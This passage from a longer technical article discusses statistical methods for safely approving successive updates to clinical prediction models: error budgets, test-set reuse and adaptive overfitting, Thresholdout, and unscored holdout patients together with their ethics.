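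### Limiting errors and losses over a model's lifetime

Several methods from 2026 drop the window and cap errors over an unlimited series of updates. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) divides one error budget so that the k-th update receives a share proportional to 1/k². These shares add up to a finite total however many updates follow. With a 5% budget, the first update would get about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the twentieth less than 0.01%. Smaller shares require more data, but the amount grows slowly.

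Balachandran also reduces the number of patients whose diagnosis doctors have to confirm. Patients who get the same answer from the old and new versions cannot contribute to a difference in accuracy, so doctors need to check only those whose answer changed. If the versions disagree on fewer than 2% of patients, accuracy cannot have fallen by 2 points, and no confirmed diagnoses, or labels, are needed. In tests on text, documents and photographs, this approach certified 56% of harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for ordinary sampling. This reduction is less useful for a rare condition, because a small share of changed answers could include most of the patients who have it.

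Balachandran writes that the error budget "rules out bio-creep in the family-wise sense". This means that no update is likely to lose more than its own margin, but the budget does not limit the total loss. An update is judged "safe" if it loses less than the margin relative to the version before it. With a margin of 2 points, twenty updates correctly judged safe could together lose almost 40 points.

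Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, prevent small losses from adding up by holding every version to the same fixed limit. They studied language-model systems that analyse data, including one that decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance to the body. The limit is a false positive rate of 4.5%, and the chance of ever approving a version that exceeds it is at most 0.5%. In the drug example, repeated updates pushed the false positive rate as high as 9.8% without this check. The check kept the rate at or below 4.5%, and the system retained 82% of the statistical power that the best valid updates could have given. But Sun and colleagues could simulate as many new test datasets as they wanted and knew the right answer for each, which a hospital cannot do with real patients.

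Whatever the comparator, a manufacturer also has to require the right kind of evidence. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares a non-inferiority test, which approves an update only if the data rule out a loss above a set limit, with a lenient rule that approves it unless the data show significant harm. In a simulation with 512 test cases in each of 32 groups, an update's loss in one group was slightly over the limit. The lenient rule approved the update 99.7% of the time and the non-inferiority test 2.6%. The lenient rule is easier to pass with less data, so it would be especially risky for a series of small local updates. However, in an experiment with handwritten digits, the non-inferiority test kept the old model every time, even when an update had improved average accuracy, because there was too little data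 to rule out a loss in every group.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives a formula for the total loss. The developer compares each update with a fixed reference version and replaces the reference only after a "bridge test" against the previous one. If ε is the margin for ordinary updates and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the margins for the bridge tests, then

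largest total loss = ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

With a margin of 2 points for updates and 1 point for each of three bridge tests, the current version can be at most 5 points worse than the original, however many updates came in between, provided that none of the tests gave a wrong result. This limit is clearer than BAC's, but showing that an update is within it may take a lot of data. In Lonkar's simulation, with 5,000 test cases per measure and another 5,000 to check the scoring method, the procedure approved only 53% of updates that were better by a quarter of the scale.

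The formula also assumes that every comparison concerns the same population. If the intensive-care unit has begun to admit older and frailer patients, a 1-point loss measured in 2026 and another measured in 2029 cannot be added to give a 2-point loss for either group of patients. To measure the alarm's total loss, the manufacturer would have to keep the original version working and run both versions on the same recent patients.

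## An intensive-care model tested again and again on the same patients

Data from recent patients with a confirmed diagnosis is expensive to collect. For the intensive-care alarm, two doctors would have to review every chart, so a manufacturer with twenty updates will be tempted to test them all on the same holdout patients. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a page about the agency's own research, calls this natural but warns that a model "can end up overfitting to the test dataset". The model then performs better on those patients than on others.

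This can happen even if no test patient enters the training data, as long as the developer keeps changing the model in response to the test results.

### How a model comes to fit patients it never trained on

In an invented example, a test set has 100 patients whose outcomes are coin flips, so no model can be right more than half the time on new patients. A developer submits 100 models that guess at random and learns only whether each was right for more than 50 patients. Nearly half pass by luck, with an average accuracy of about 54%. The developer then builds a new model that takes a majority vote among those that passed. This model is right for roughly 70% of the test patients, but still only 50% of new ones. With 10,000 test patients, the same procedure would give about 52%, because luck makes less difference in a larger group.

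Few developers would do this on purpose, but ordinary work can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout records was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each variable on the holdout records had fitted the classifier to them, even though it looked like good practice.

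Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish the problem of reusing test patients from two familiar ones: picking a candidate that scored well by luck, and accumulating false approvals over many tests. Both would happen even with new patients every time. Reuse adds adaptive dependence, meaning that the test data have partly shaped later candidates. Standard corrections for multiple testing assume no such dependence.

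To avoid accepting updates that scored well by chance, Sunaryono splits the labelled data into three parts and uses each part to test the update chosen on the other two. Together with a stricter pass mark, this cut the share of accepted updates that were no real improvement from 20% to zero in 12 clinical tasks. But the method assesses one update at a time, so it does not correct for adaptive dependence or limit errors over a series of updates tested on the same patients.

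There is good evidence that adaptive dependence does little harm in some fields. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of photographs that developers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. The original test sets contain 10,000 images or more, though, while a clinical one may contain a few hundred patients. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, covers the worst case. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n patients, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier results, the largest error can grow as √(k/n), which is about 3.6 times as large for 50 models.

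### What to tell the developer after a test

The safest option is to test each version on new patients. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) takes this position, allowing a developer to use a test dataset only once, on a finished system. Lonkar likewise collects a new sample after freezing each candidate. The drawback is the number of patients. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for T tests, each on new data:

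patients per test = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the chance that any of the T estimates is wrong by more than ε. With δ at 5% and ε at 5 percentage points, twenty tests of accuracy need about 1,340 patients each, or about 26,700 in total.

A manufacturer can instead sequester the dataset by having someone outside the development team keep the records and run the tests. FDA's guidance on change control plans asks for sequestered test data, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes. Sequestering stops developers from studying the test patients or training on them, but they can still adapt the model to the scores. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) found in simulations that models came to fit the test set even when the developer received only one overall score per test.

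The custodian of the data therefore also has to limit what the developer learns from each test. One way is to round the results, for example by reporting AUC to the nearest 0.05. Most small changes to the model then leave the reported score the same, so the developer cannot tell which of them happened to suit the test patients. A related method, the Ladder, reports a score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) tested these defences against a simulated attacker that made 8,000 queries on a test set of 200 cases. With exact scores, the attacker inflated its result by 3.24 units, about twice the threshold for a successful attack (1.64). Drawing a fresh subsample for each query reduced the inflation to 1.37, and rounding and the Ladder each reduced it to zero.

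These defences weaken when the custodian reports several measures. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four collections of tests for language models, using up to 32,768 submissions. When the attacker saw only new best overall scores, its final model came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. No manufacturer would submit thousands of versions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But a report of sensitivity, specificity, calibration and results for each group of patients gives a developer much more to adapt to than a single number.

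Hospitals still need those details on the label, but the manufacturer reads it too. For a similar problem, Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset just for accurate estimates. The custodian could use one set of patients to decide whether to approve a version and another to measure the performance reported on the label. The developer would still learn something from the label, but not about the patients used for approval.

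### Thresholdout: hiding the test patients behind noise

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers a developer's questions about the holdout data. The custodian chooses a tolerance, an amount of random noise and a budget. For each model the developer submits, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout data.
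2. It adds random noise to the tolerance and checks whether the two accuracies differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it reports the training accuracy.
4. If they do, it reports the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the tolerance is 4 percentage points. If a model has 86% accuracy in training and 84% on the holdout data, the developer receives the answer "86%" and learns only that the two figures are close. If a model has 92% in training and 84% on the holdout data, the developer might receive "84.6%", which is the holdout accuracy with noise added, and learn that the model is overfitted to the training data. The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any one patient, a property called differential privacy. Because the developer cannot detect the effect of individual patients,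 it is hard to build a model around their peculiarities.

In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

But a tolerance of 4 points is twice the alarm's non-inferiority margin, so a loss that the manufacturer has promised to detect could go unnoticed. A smaller tolerance would use up the budget sooner. The mathematical guarantee also requires about 4.5 million holdout records for twenty queries, a 5% chance of error, answers within 5 points and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues got good results with 10,000 records, but only with settings that their proof does not cover.

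Thresholdout applies to averages over patients, but AUC is an average over pairs of patients, so Gossmann and colleagues extended some of its guarantees to AUC in 2018. They ran larger experiments in 2021, and DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC* provides the code. A simulated developer trained five types of classifier, from logistic regression to random forests, through 30 rounds of changes, each time keeping the model with the highest AUC on one fixed test set. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times and also tried the method on models for detecting bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans.

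Simply reusing the test data pushed the reported AUC well above the true one. The adapted Thresholdout substantially reduced this inflation, but its estimates were less certain. DIDSR calls the extra uncertainty mild, though it could still matter for an update with a narrow margin.

### Fifteen tests and 32,767 hypotheses

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) considered the most restrictive option, in which the developer learns only whether the custodian approved each version. The paper came out of the project between FDA and Feng's university, and the researchers wanted a method that works with the few hundred patients typical of medical test sets.

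Even a one-bit answer influences what the developer does next. The developer may propose a different version 2 depending on whether version 1 was approved or refused, and each possible version 2 can lead to two possible third versions. Three tests therefore involve 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible versions, and T tests involve 2^T − 1, which is 32,767 for 15 tests.

The developer will submit only 15 of the tree's 32,767 versions, but which 15 depends partly on the test patients. The branching tree solves this problem because its full set of versions doesn't depend on those patients. If the chance of a false approval anywhere in the tree is at most 10%, it is also at most 10% along whichever path the developer takes. The plain Bonferroni correction splits that 10% evenly across all the versions, which leaves a significance level of about 0.000003 for each test.

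To pass at that level, a version has to beat its comparator by about 4.5 standard errors, instead of 1.3 for a single test at 10%. In the earlier example of two similar versions and 300 patients, the standard error was 0.016, so the measured gain in AUC would have to be at least 0.07 instead of 0.02. Few updates to a mature model would raise AUC that much.

Feng and colleagues recover some of this lost power by recycling the error allowance. When a version passes, its allowance moves to the tests that follow. This is legitimate because a correct approval uses up none of the permitted error, and after a false approval, the family-wise error rate does not count any further ones.

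The next table shows how this works for three tests, starting with 10% split equally among the seven possible versions. As in the paper's simulations, 80% of the allowance from an approved version goes to the next test, and 80% of what remains goes to the one after that if the next test fails.

| Answers so far | Version tested next | Error allowance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.43% |
| Approved | 2 | 2.57% |
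| Approved, refused | 3 | 1.66% |
| Approved, approved | 3 | 3.49% |
| Refused, refused | 3 | 1.43% |

With 15 tests, recycling from an equal split would not be enough, because even after 14 approvals in a row the last test would have an allowance of only about 0.000015. The developer can also give more of the initial allowance to the paths that seem likely. In the extreme case, a developer who is sure that every version will pass can put the full 10% on the first test and carry it forward to the next test after each approval. A single refusal would then end the series.

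The researchers add two more refinements that use the similarity between versions. Versions trained on mostly the same data tend to do well or badly on the same test patients. If two were identical, testing the second would add no new chance of error. One refinement calculates how much extra risk of error each test adds during a run of refusals, and sets a more lenient threshold where the versions are highly correlated.

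In the other method, the developer writes an exact retraining plan before the first test, including the data stream, the number of training records and the method for choosing settings. The custodian uses this plan to generate hypothetical versions of the model, which nobody deploys and whose results nobody sees. The more closely a real version resembles its planned counterpart, the easier it is to approve. A developer who followed the plan exactly would in effect be correcting for about 15 tests instead of 32,767. A manufacturer with a change control plan has to describe its retraining procedure anyway, and with this method it can gain approval more easily by describing the procedure precisely and following it closely.

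### What happened in the simulations

The first simulation tested whether the methods prevent false approvals. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer had 50 attempts and a test set of 100 patients. They nudged the weights of irrelevant variables up or down, and kept moving them in the same direction after each approval. The naive procedure tested every version at the 10% level and revealed only whether it had passed.

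The naive procedure approved at least one inferior model in 75% of 400 repetitions. It indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when AUC had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept the chance of a false approval at or below 10%.

The 75% reflects the number of tests as well as adaptation. Even with new patients for each test, fifty independent tests of borderline versions, each with a 10% chance of false approval, would produce at least one false approval more than 99% of the time. The AUC figures are more informative because they show successive approvals leading steadily in the wrong direction. They also show that one-bit reporting gives little protection unless the custodian also corrects the pass mark.

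The second simulation measured how many good updates each method let through. The developer retrained a model on a growing dataset and could run up to 15 tests on the same 800 patients.

| Method | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal split, no recycling | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, with allowance for correlation between successive versions | 5 |
| Recycling, with a prespecified retraining plan | 5.5 |

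The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the retraining plan and 0.75 with the equal split. Most of the extra approvals came from recycling, which requires no plan.

Each approval also raised by 0.01 the gain in AUC that the next version had to show. If the first test requires only some improvement over the original, a fifth approval shows a gain of more than 0.04. The developer gets a rough measure of progress from yes-or-no answers. The rising standard makes bio-creep less likely, although a new version could still pass while being worse than the latest approved one.

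Sun and colleagues recently extended this approach to developers who submit several candidates per round. Their method, REUSE, gives more of the error allowance to early rounds and to histories with few approvals, since there are fewer such histories to cover. They tested it by having a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest type from map data, reusing the same 2,000 test cases for 200 rounds. Picking the best scorer each time led to 75 false approvals in 30 runs, almost a fifth of the approvals made that way. REUSE made none, and its final model improved almost as much (by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04).

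Splitting the allowance equally over all 1,600 comparisons also led to no false approvals, but the final model improved by only 2.35 points. In the first round, REUSE gives each candidate 1/32 of the total allowance and the equal split gives it 1/1,600, so REUSE can accept large early improvements that the equal split would miss. With 10,000 test cases the difference nearly disappeared (7.19 and 6.90 points), so how the custodian divides the allowance matters most when there are few test patients.

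### Predicting low blood pressure with 500 reused admissions

Feng and colleagues also tried their methods on a model that predicts acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, 30 minutes ahead. The data came from eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays. An episode of hypotension was any five-minute period in which mean arterial pressure averaged below 65 mmHg. The model used the patient's age, sex, height and weight, as well as blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate at the time of prediction and five minutes earlier.

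The researchers trained the original model on 40 admissions and added one admission at each step. They then tested up to 15 retrained versions on the same 500 admissions. A version had to pass three tests in order:

1. Its average predicted risk is not more than 5 percentage points below the actual rate of episodes.
2. Its average predicted risk is not more than 5 points above the actual rate.
3. Its AUC exceeds the original model's by the required amount, which rises by 0.01 after each approval.

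A version that predicts an average risk of 23% when the actual rate is 20% passes the second test only if the data rule out a gap of more than 5 percentage points. A version that ranks patients better but overstates their risk too much fails before the custodian looks at its AUC.

In 40 repetitions, the methods ranked in the same order as before, with the prespecified plan first. The differences were smaller because the model improved rapidly at the start and slowly afterwards. A model trained on 40 admissions can still improve a lot, so some of its updates would pass even a strict test. A commercial model trained on thousands of patients would gain less from each update, and the choice of method might then matter more.

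The calibration requirement is also weak if episodes are rare. If the true rate were 4%, a version that halved every patient's predicted risk would be off by only 2 percentage points on average and could pass. At a fixed alarm threshold, it might miss many of the episodes the original caught. A manufacturer could prevent this by making the margin proportional to the event rate and adding a test of sensitivity at the threshold doctors use.

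Reusing the same patients is also less necessary than usual for hypotension, because the bedside monitor records the outcome within about half an hour. A large hospital could collect 500 new admissions without asking a doctor to review any of them. The method is more useful for a model like the intensive-care alarm, whose reference standard depends on expert judgement.

### When the test patients are out of date

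All these guarantees apply to the population from which the holdout patients came. Suppose the manufacturer collected its test set in 2026 and is still using it in 2029. The chance of a false approval is still at most 10%, but a false approval means approving a version that is worse for the 2026 population. If a new treatment has changed the relation between blood pressure and collapse, the test can approve a version that is no worse for the 2026 population but is worse for current patients. It can also reject a version that is better for current patients because that version does badly on the 2026 test set. AEGIS, a sepsis update gate described later, has the same limitation because its test set is static.

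The manufacturer therefore has to refresh the dataset from time to time. If it replaces all the patients at once, nothing the developer learned from the old ones can bias the new test, and the tree starts again from a single branch. The table compares three schedules for twenty quarterly tests, using the same target as before, a 5% chance that any estimate of accuracy is off by more than 5 points. The second and third assume one-bit answers.

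| Schedule | Possible versions to correct for | Patients per dataset | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset every quarter | 20 | 1,340 | 26,700 |
| New dataset every year | 75 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Same dataset for five years | 1,048,575 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

With a new dataset every year, each dataset is used for four tests and has to allow for 15 possible model versions, for a total of 75 over five years. This requires less than a third as many patients as a new dataset every quarter, and no dataset is in use for more than a year. After retiring a dataset, the custodian can also release its detailed results and let the developer train on its patient data. Keeping one dataset for five years requires the fewest patients, but by the end its guarantee may apply to a patient population that has since changed.

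Partial refreshing replaces some of the patients at a time, for example 250 out of 1,000 every quarter. This spreads out the labelling work and lets the test set follow gradual changes in the population. But the developer's earlier results still depend on the 750 patients who remain, so the developer cannot restart the tree. If a version's accuracy is inflated by 4 points on the old patients and not at all on the new ones, the combined score is inflated by 3 points. The methods of Feng and colleagues assume one fixed dataset from one population, and Sun and colleagues leave periodically refreshed test sets to future work. Under either approach, a manufacturer would need to decide how to divide new records among training, validation and test sets. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes three workflows for doing this.

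Partial refreshing offers a useful check for overfitting. The manufacturer can run the original and current versions on both the old and the new patients, as in Burgon and colleagues' method. Suppose the original has an AUC of 0.80 in both groups, while the current version has 0.86 on the old patients and 0.82 on the new ones. The original's equal scores suggest that the new patients are no harder, so two-thirds of the 0.06 improvement did not carry over to them. The current version may have overfitted to the old patients, or it may have learned something about them that is no longer true. Either way, the manufacturer should not promise hospitals an improvement of 0.06.

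Replacing all the test data once a year is the better default if the manufacturer can afford it, because its guarantee is simple and the data stay reasonably current.

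## Risk scores that alter the outcomes they predict: leaving some patients unscored

Testing on new patients every year protects against overfitting, but their outcomes can still be misleading if their doctors saw the model's scores and acted on them. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of instability for a group of patients, which is correct if they aren't treated. Doctors treat everyone at 30% or above, and treatment halves the risk, so only 20% become unstable. The manufacturer retrains the model on these outcomes, and the new version predicts a 20% risk for similar patients. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating them and their risk returns to 40%.

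| Version | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Patients who become unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% |

The patients and the treatment stay the same throughout. If the manufacturer's change control plan was to retrain on recent patients, the manufacturer may have followed it exactly.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) call this naive updating, because the developer refits the model as if nobody had acted on the old scores. They warn that FDA's 2019 proposal to allow updates with performance monitoring is "potentially seriously flawed" for this reason. Naive updating can also distort what a model learns about a single risk factor. Suppose a drug makes emergency admission more likely, the risk score reflects this, and doctors take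 high-risk patients off the drug. The data used for scoring still list the drug, but fewer of these patients are admitted, so the next version of the model underestimates the drug's danger.

### Why a successful model can look broken

In the earlier ten-patient example, version 1 of the alarm flagged patients A, B, C and D, and patients A, B, D and F became unstable. Suppose doctors now respond to the alarms and prevent instability in A and B. The model's predictions are the same, but its measured performance gets worse.

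| Measure | Nobody responds | Treatment protects A and B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| Specificity | 83% | 63% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 25% |
| Expected and actual cases | 4.0 and 4 | 4.0 and 2 |

A monitoring team that saw only the right-hand column might withdraw an alarm that had just helped two patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the prediction with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure doesn't fall, the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

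Doctors respond to risk scores. After hospitals introduced TREWS, a sepsis warning system, doctors became more likely to order antibiotics and ordered them sooner, according to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022).

Some predictions cause the outcome instead of preventing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a high predicted risk of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the model appears to have been right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after release and still harm patients, and that a fall in its ability to rank them by risk may mean it is helping them. A rise or fall in accuracy among patients whose doctors saw the scores is therefore poor evidence of whether the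 model works as intended.

An ordinary holdout dataset has the same problem, because those patients' doctors also saw the scores. In the opening example, 20% of the holdout patients would become unstable. A version that predicted 20% would look perfectly calibrated, while one that correctly predicted that 40% would become unstable without treatment would appear to overestimate the risk. A larger dataset would make these results more precise but would not remove the bias.

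The developer also cannot simply use high-risk patients whom doctors chose not to treat. Doctors usually have a reason for that choice, such as the patient looking healthier than the recorded data suggest, so these patients' outcomes would make the risk appear too low.

### What happens over successive updates

Liley and colleagues worked out what repeated naive updating does in an idealised setting. Their main result assumes that:

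- each version meets new patients from the same population, and the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes never changes;
- the developer trains each version only on the latest outcomes and on characteristics recorded before treatment;
- each version fits those outcomes perfectly;
- doctors respond to scores in the same way every time, with treatment increasing smoothly as the score rises.

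Let ρₑ be the risk that version e predicts for one kind of patient, and let h(ρ) be the actual risk once doctors have responded to a predicted risk of ρ. The next version learns that actual risk, so

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the actual risk, so h slopes downwards. Exactly one score, z, therefore satisfies h(z) = z, meaning that the model correctly predicts the risk that results from its use. If the slope of h at z is −1 or steeper, the scores do not settle unless they start at z, and end up alternating between two values. If a change in the score always produces a sufficiently smaller change in actual risk, the scores approach z, overshooting it by less each time.

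The opening example is extreme because doctors switch from no treatment to full treatment at a predicted risk of 30%. Suppose they instead treat more as the predicted risk rises, lowering the actual risk by 5 points for every 10 points predicted. Then h(ρ) = 40% − ρ/2, and successive versions predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, approaching 26.7%.

At that point the model is accurate and stable, but these patients are worse off than under version 1. Version 1 predicted a 40% risk, which led to enough treatment to lower their actual risk to 20%. The settled model predicts 26.7%, so they get less treatment and their actual risk stays at 26.7%. Liley and colleagues also give an example in which the same total amount of treatment could have prevented more events. With the settled scores, 42.8% of patients have the event, compared with 42.3% when only the high-risk group is treated. The difference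 is small, but it shows that a stable score isn't necessarily the most useful one.

Naive updating can also make a better modelling method look worse. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude model's predictions were off by 12.4 percentage points on average. A better method was off by 5.6 points when nobody acted on the scores, but by 19.7 points after doctors had acted on the crude model's scores. A hospital that compared 12.4 with 19.7 would keep the crude model.

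Real hospitals do not meet these assumptions, and drift or small samples would blur the pattern. But the problem occurs even when the population is stable and the model fits perfectly, so drift and poor data are not its cause.

### Leaving some patients unscored

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) develops a remedy that Liley and colleagues had suggested. Shortly before each update, the hospital selects some patients at random and produces no score for them. Their doctors can use all the usual treatments but must rely on their own judgement. The developer trains the next version only on data from these patients.

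The new version then estimates a patient's risk under usual care without the score. This differs from the risk without any treatment, because doctors recognise and treat many high-risk patients without help from a model.

The developer must also keep some unscored patients out of training and use them for testing. Once their outcomes are known, the developer can run both the old and the new version on their records. Neither score can have affected their care, so the comparison is fair. Burgon and colleagues' measures of learning and potential would also be free of treatment effects if every test set consisted of unscored patients.

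A random unscored group closely resembles the control arm of a clinical trial. If 40% of unscored patients become unstable and 20% of similar scored patients do, the score and the treatment it prompts have halved the risk. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that an unscored group and a control arm serve different purposes. A trial ends when researchers know whether the treatment works, but a hospital would need new unscored patients for every update, even after showing that the score helps.

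Doctors who see scores for most patients may also learn which combinations of signs produce a high score and apply this knowledge to unscored patients. To prevent this, the developer could randomise whole hospitals, so that a doctor sees scores for all patients or none. But a few hospitals may not represent the whole population.

### How many patients to leave unscored

With too few unscored patients, the next version is inaccurate for everyone who receives a score. With too many, a large group goes without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this trade-off as

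ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the total number of patients, n is the number left unscored, k₁ is the average cost for an unscored patient, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient scored by a model trained on n unscored patients. If the cost is the number of adverse events, k₁ and k₂(n) are event rates. A best size for the unscored group exists if k₁ does not depend on n, if more training data always help but by less each time, and if a good enough model is better than no score. At that size, the harm from leaving one more patient unscored equals the total benefit to the scored patients from the slightly better model.

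In an invented example, there are 100,000 patients, the event rate is 0.40 without a score, and it is 0.30 + 2/√n with one. The total is then

ℓ(n) = 0.40n + (0.30 + 2/√n)(100,000 − n)

| Unscored patients | Events among unscored | Events among scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 160 | 39,840 | 40,000 |
| 2,000 | 800 | 33,800 | 34,600 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 31,200 | 33,200 |
| 10,700 | 4,300 | 28,500 | 32,800 |
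| 20,000 | 8,000 | 25,100 | 33,100 |
| 30,000 | 12,000 | 21,800 | 33,800 |

The best size is about 10,700 patients. A model trained on 400 patients is no better than having no score, and one trained on fewer would do harm. Compared with the best size, using 2,000 leads to about 1,800 more events, while using 30,000 leads to only about 1,000 more, even though it is much further from the best size. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise developers to err on the large side, because the harm from missing the best size grows at most linearly above it but can grow faster below it.

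The hard part is estimating k₂(n), since it requires the cost of models that nobody has used. The researchers suggest training models on smaller samples of existing data, measuring their errors, and converting those errors into harm using expert opinion or a few direct measurements. They offer two algorithms for finding the best size from a limited number of such estimates:

1. The parametric algorithm fits a curve of the form k₂(n) = an^(−b) + c. It repeatedly adds an estimate at the sample size expected to narrow the confidence interval for the best n the most.
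2. The emulation algorithm starts with a similar curve but lets the data bend it. It adds estimates where they are most likely to reveal a lower total cost, and stops when the expected improvement is small.

The first algorithm was more precise when the assumed curve was right, but it gave a poor size when the true curve had a bump. The researchers therefore recommend the second if the two give different sizes.

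They applied both algorithms to ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. The example assumes 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is about 400,000. It also assumes that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk, and that aspirin reduces a treated woman's risk to 37% of its original level.

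| Algorithm | Best number unscored | Range | Expected cases in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 10,271 | 8,103 to 12,438 | 8,172 |
| Emulation | 13,313 | 9,210 to 17,619 | 8,164 |

The ranges are not directly comparable because the first is a 90% confidence interval, while the second covers sizes with more than a 10% chance of doing better than the estimated minimum. The two recommended sizes differ by about 3,000 women, but the expected number of cases differs by only eight, so a rough estimate of the best size is good enough.

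Only about 3% of the women would go without a score. The paper gives two figures for the rate of pre-eclampsia without ASPRE, 2.2% and 2.35%, which would mean 8,800 or 9,400 cases in total. At those rates, leaving 10,271 women unscored would cause roughly 17 to 32 extra cases among them. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers did not have the original ASPRE data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic data.

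Unscored groups work best in large populations. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions that include continuing drift, that the excess cost of never updating a model, or of updating it naively, grows at least in proportion to the number of patients, N. With an unscored group and frequent enough updates, the excess cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients would mean four times the excess cost.

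The trade-off is much worse in a single hospital. If the invented example had 2,000 patients instead of 100,000, the best size for the unscored group would be about 960. The total number of events would fall only to about 760, from 800 with no scores at all. A hospital that wanted its own local version would therefore have to withhold scores from almost half its patients for a small benefit.

### Is it right to withhold a useful score?

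In the invented example with 100,000 patients, about 860 of the 10,700 unscored patients have an event that the score would have prevented. Leaving only 2,000 patients unscored reduces that number to about 110 but leads to roughly 1,800 more events overall. The unscored patients bear the harm, while most of the benefit goes to patients who arrive after the update.

A doctor's duty is to the current patient, and using a helpful risk score is part of good care. Researchers usually justify a randomised trial by genuine uncertainty about which arm is better, but Chislett and colleagues explain that this does not justify leaving patients unscored. If the score is known to help, withholding it makes care worse, and if it does not help, the hospital has no reason to use it.

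Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that scoring every patient can also be unethical. Leaving a group unscored harms only the patients in that group, whereas a naive update can underestimate the risk for every high-risk patient. If there is no workable alternative, a hospital that protects earlier patients by scoring everyone harms later ones.

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but probably produce an unrepresentative sample, and the next version of the model might then work poorly for groups that seldom volunteer. Random selection without consent avoids this bias, but Chislett and colleagues warn that it could damage trust in the health service. Randomising whole hospitals gives all patients in one place the same care, but it makes a patient's care depend on where they live.

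Chislett and colleagues consider leaving a group of patients unscored potentially defensible for one real model, SPARRA, but "a gross violation" of research ethics for another, the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA predicts the risk of emergency admission in Scotland over the next year. General practitioners receive updated scores every month and combine them with much other information, so a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. A missed alert could be fatal, and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent.

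That distinction is persuasive, and it would rule out an unscored group for the intensive-care alarm once the hospital knows the alarm helps. But the feedback is also likely to be strongest for such models, because doctors act on their warnings quickly. Pre-eclampsia is harder to judge. Leaving some women unscored would cause few extra cases, but the condition is serious, and a woman who later learned she had gone unscored could reasonably object.

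### Learning from patients whom doctors have treated

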